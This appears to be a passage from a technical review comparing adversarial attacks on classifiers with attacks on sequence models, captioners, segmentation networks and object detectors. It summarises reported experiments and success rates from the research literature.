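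Some targets are impossible to reach. A language model computes thousands of logits from a much shorter vector, which can leave some tokens unable to rank first. For example, suppose the vector has a single value h and the logits of three words are −h, 0 and h. The third word has the highest logit when h is positive, and the first word does when h is negative. The second word ties with them when h is zero, but it never has the highest logit alone.

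*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) checked 150 language and translation models and found tokens that can never be the top prediction in 13 of them. These tokens were very infrequent, so they would seldom matter to an attacker. A single-label classifier can have the same defect if it has many more labels than internal features.

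The proof by Jiang and Haghtalab that a common type of transformer can produce any output does not depend on the output being a sequence. Each layer adds its result to its input, giving x + g(x), and normalisation keeps g(x) within a fixed range. Suppose x is a single number and g(x) is continuous and always between −3 and 3. As x goes from very negative to very positive, x + g(x) does too, passing through every value in between. But to get an output of 1,000, the attacker needs an x between 997 and 1,003, which may be far from the original input.

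Attacks on classifiers also succeed more often when the target label fits the document. When Qaraei and Babbar tried to add a label only to documents that already had a related one, the two lowest success rates rose from about 2% each to 16% and 12%. The two higher rates rose only slightly, from 49% to 54% and from 37% to 38%.

### Fooling the classifier inside a captioner

An attacker might try to control a caption by fooling only the captioner's image-recognition network. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* tested this with 800 ImageNet photographs that the network Inception-v3 classified correctly. Two standard attacks made Inception-v3 output a randomly chosen wrong label for every photograph. The altered photographs were then given to Show-and-Tell, a captioner that uses Inception-v3 to process images.

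To count as a success, the caption only had to contain a word from the target label or from one of its broader categories, up to five levels above it. If the target was "broccoli", for example, "vegetable" or "food" would be enough.

| Attack | Aimed at | Success on captions | Average perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's image attack | the classifier | 22.4% | 2.87 |
| Iterated fast gradient sign | the classifier | 34.5% | 15.60 |
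| Show-and-Fool | the whole captioner | 95.8% | 2.21 |

Success in the last row required an exact match with a complete caption, yet the success rate was far higher and the average perturbation smaller. That test used different photographs, from a captioning dataset, so the comparison is not exact. The classifier attacks may have had even less effect than the table suggests, because broad words such as "food" could appear in a caption by chance and the paper does not report how often they appeared before the attack.

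This difference is likely because a classifier attack only has to make one label outscore the others. It can leave intact much of the network's other information about the image, which the captioner uses. If training on captions had also changed the captioner's copy of Inception-v3, the attacks would have had to transfer to a slightly different network.

The paper concludes that captioning models are inherently harder to attack than classifiers, but its experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that fooling the classifier does not give control of the caption. An attack optimised for the caption itself worked very well.

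### Differences that remain

Five differences between sequence models and single-label classifiers hold up, but most of them also occur in classifiers that output many labels.

| Difference from a single-label classifier | Many labels per document | Image segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Several conditions to meet at once | yes | yes, one per pixel |
| Earlier outputs feed into later ones | usually not | usually not |
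| Output length can vary | the number of labels can | no |
| Small input changes can alter the correct answer | yes, for text | rarely |
| Success can be partial | yes | yes |

Segmentation attacks must satisfy far more conditions than most sequence attacks. In *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) attacked street scenes with more than 2 million pixels each and tried to make the model mislabel every pixel. A single weight on the attack loss cannot suit so many conditions, so they gave each pixel its own weight, much as Carlini and Wagner did for each audio frame.

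For every model tested on these images, the largest change to any pixel value averaged less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Saving the image in that format would round away many of the changes, so the result is better evidence of the models' sensitivity than of a practical threat. Any wrong label at a pixel also counted as a success, but attackers can aim for specific labels too. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes perturbations that make a network output a fixed segmentation, and others that remove one class of object while keeping the rest of the segmentation. The first is like forcing a whole transcript, and the second is like removing a word from a translation without changing the other words.

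Rony and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted labels of 99% of the pixels, which could leave about 21,000 pixels correctly labeled. They also made the attack gradually ignore the hardest pixels so that it would not enlarge the perturbation just to change them. A similar tolerance is riskier for text, because a single word makes up 10% of a ten-word output and can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

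Most segmentation models do not use one pixel's label as input for predicting another's, although all the labels depend on the same internal features. The same is true of the outputs of CTC recognisers and of forecasters that predict all their steps at once. Autoregressive models therefore differ even from these other sequence models, because a changed output word becomes input for later predictions and can alter the words that follow.

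Object detection is the closest parallel to variable-length output. A detector proposes boxes that may contain objects and then classifies each box. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, found that a perturbation could make the detector propose different boxes, which it might then classify correctly. Show-and-Fool has a similar problem with keywords, because changing the image can change the words around the keywords.

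Xie and colleagues responded by attacking about 3,000 overlapping boxes per image instead of 300, so that any new box was likely to be close to one already attacked. On one detector, this reduced the average precision score from 69.1% to 5.9%. The same perturbation, randomly rearranged, reduced it only to 68.7%. However, unlike an extra box, which doesn't move the others, an extra word at the start of a sentence shifts every word after it.

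Editing text can change the correct output, whereas adding faint noise to a photograph or recording does not. This happens more often when the output preserves more of the input's detail. Changing "Monday" to "Tuesday" in a film review changes the correct translation but not the sentiment label. Many-label text classifiers probably fall in between. When Qaraei and Babbar altered documents to remove a label, the average similarity to the originals was 0.67 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. When the aim was to add a label, the average was 0.30 or lower. Those averages may be low because failed attacks were counted as zero, but some of the altered documents may also have deserved the new label.
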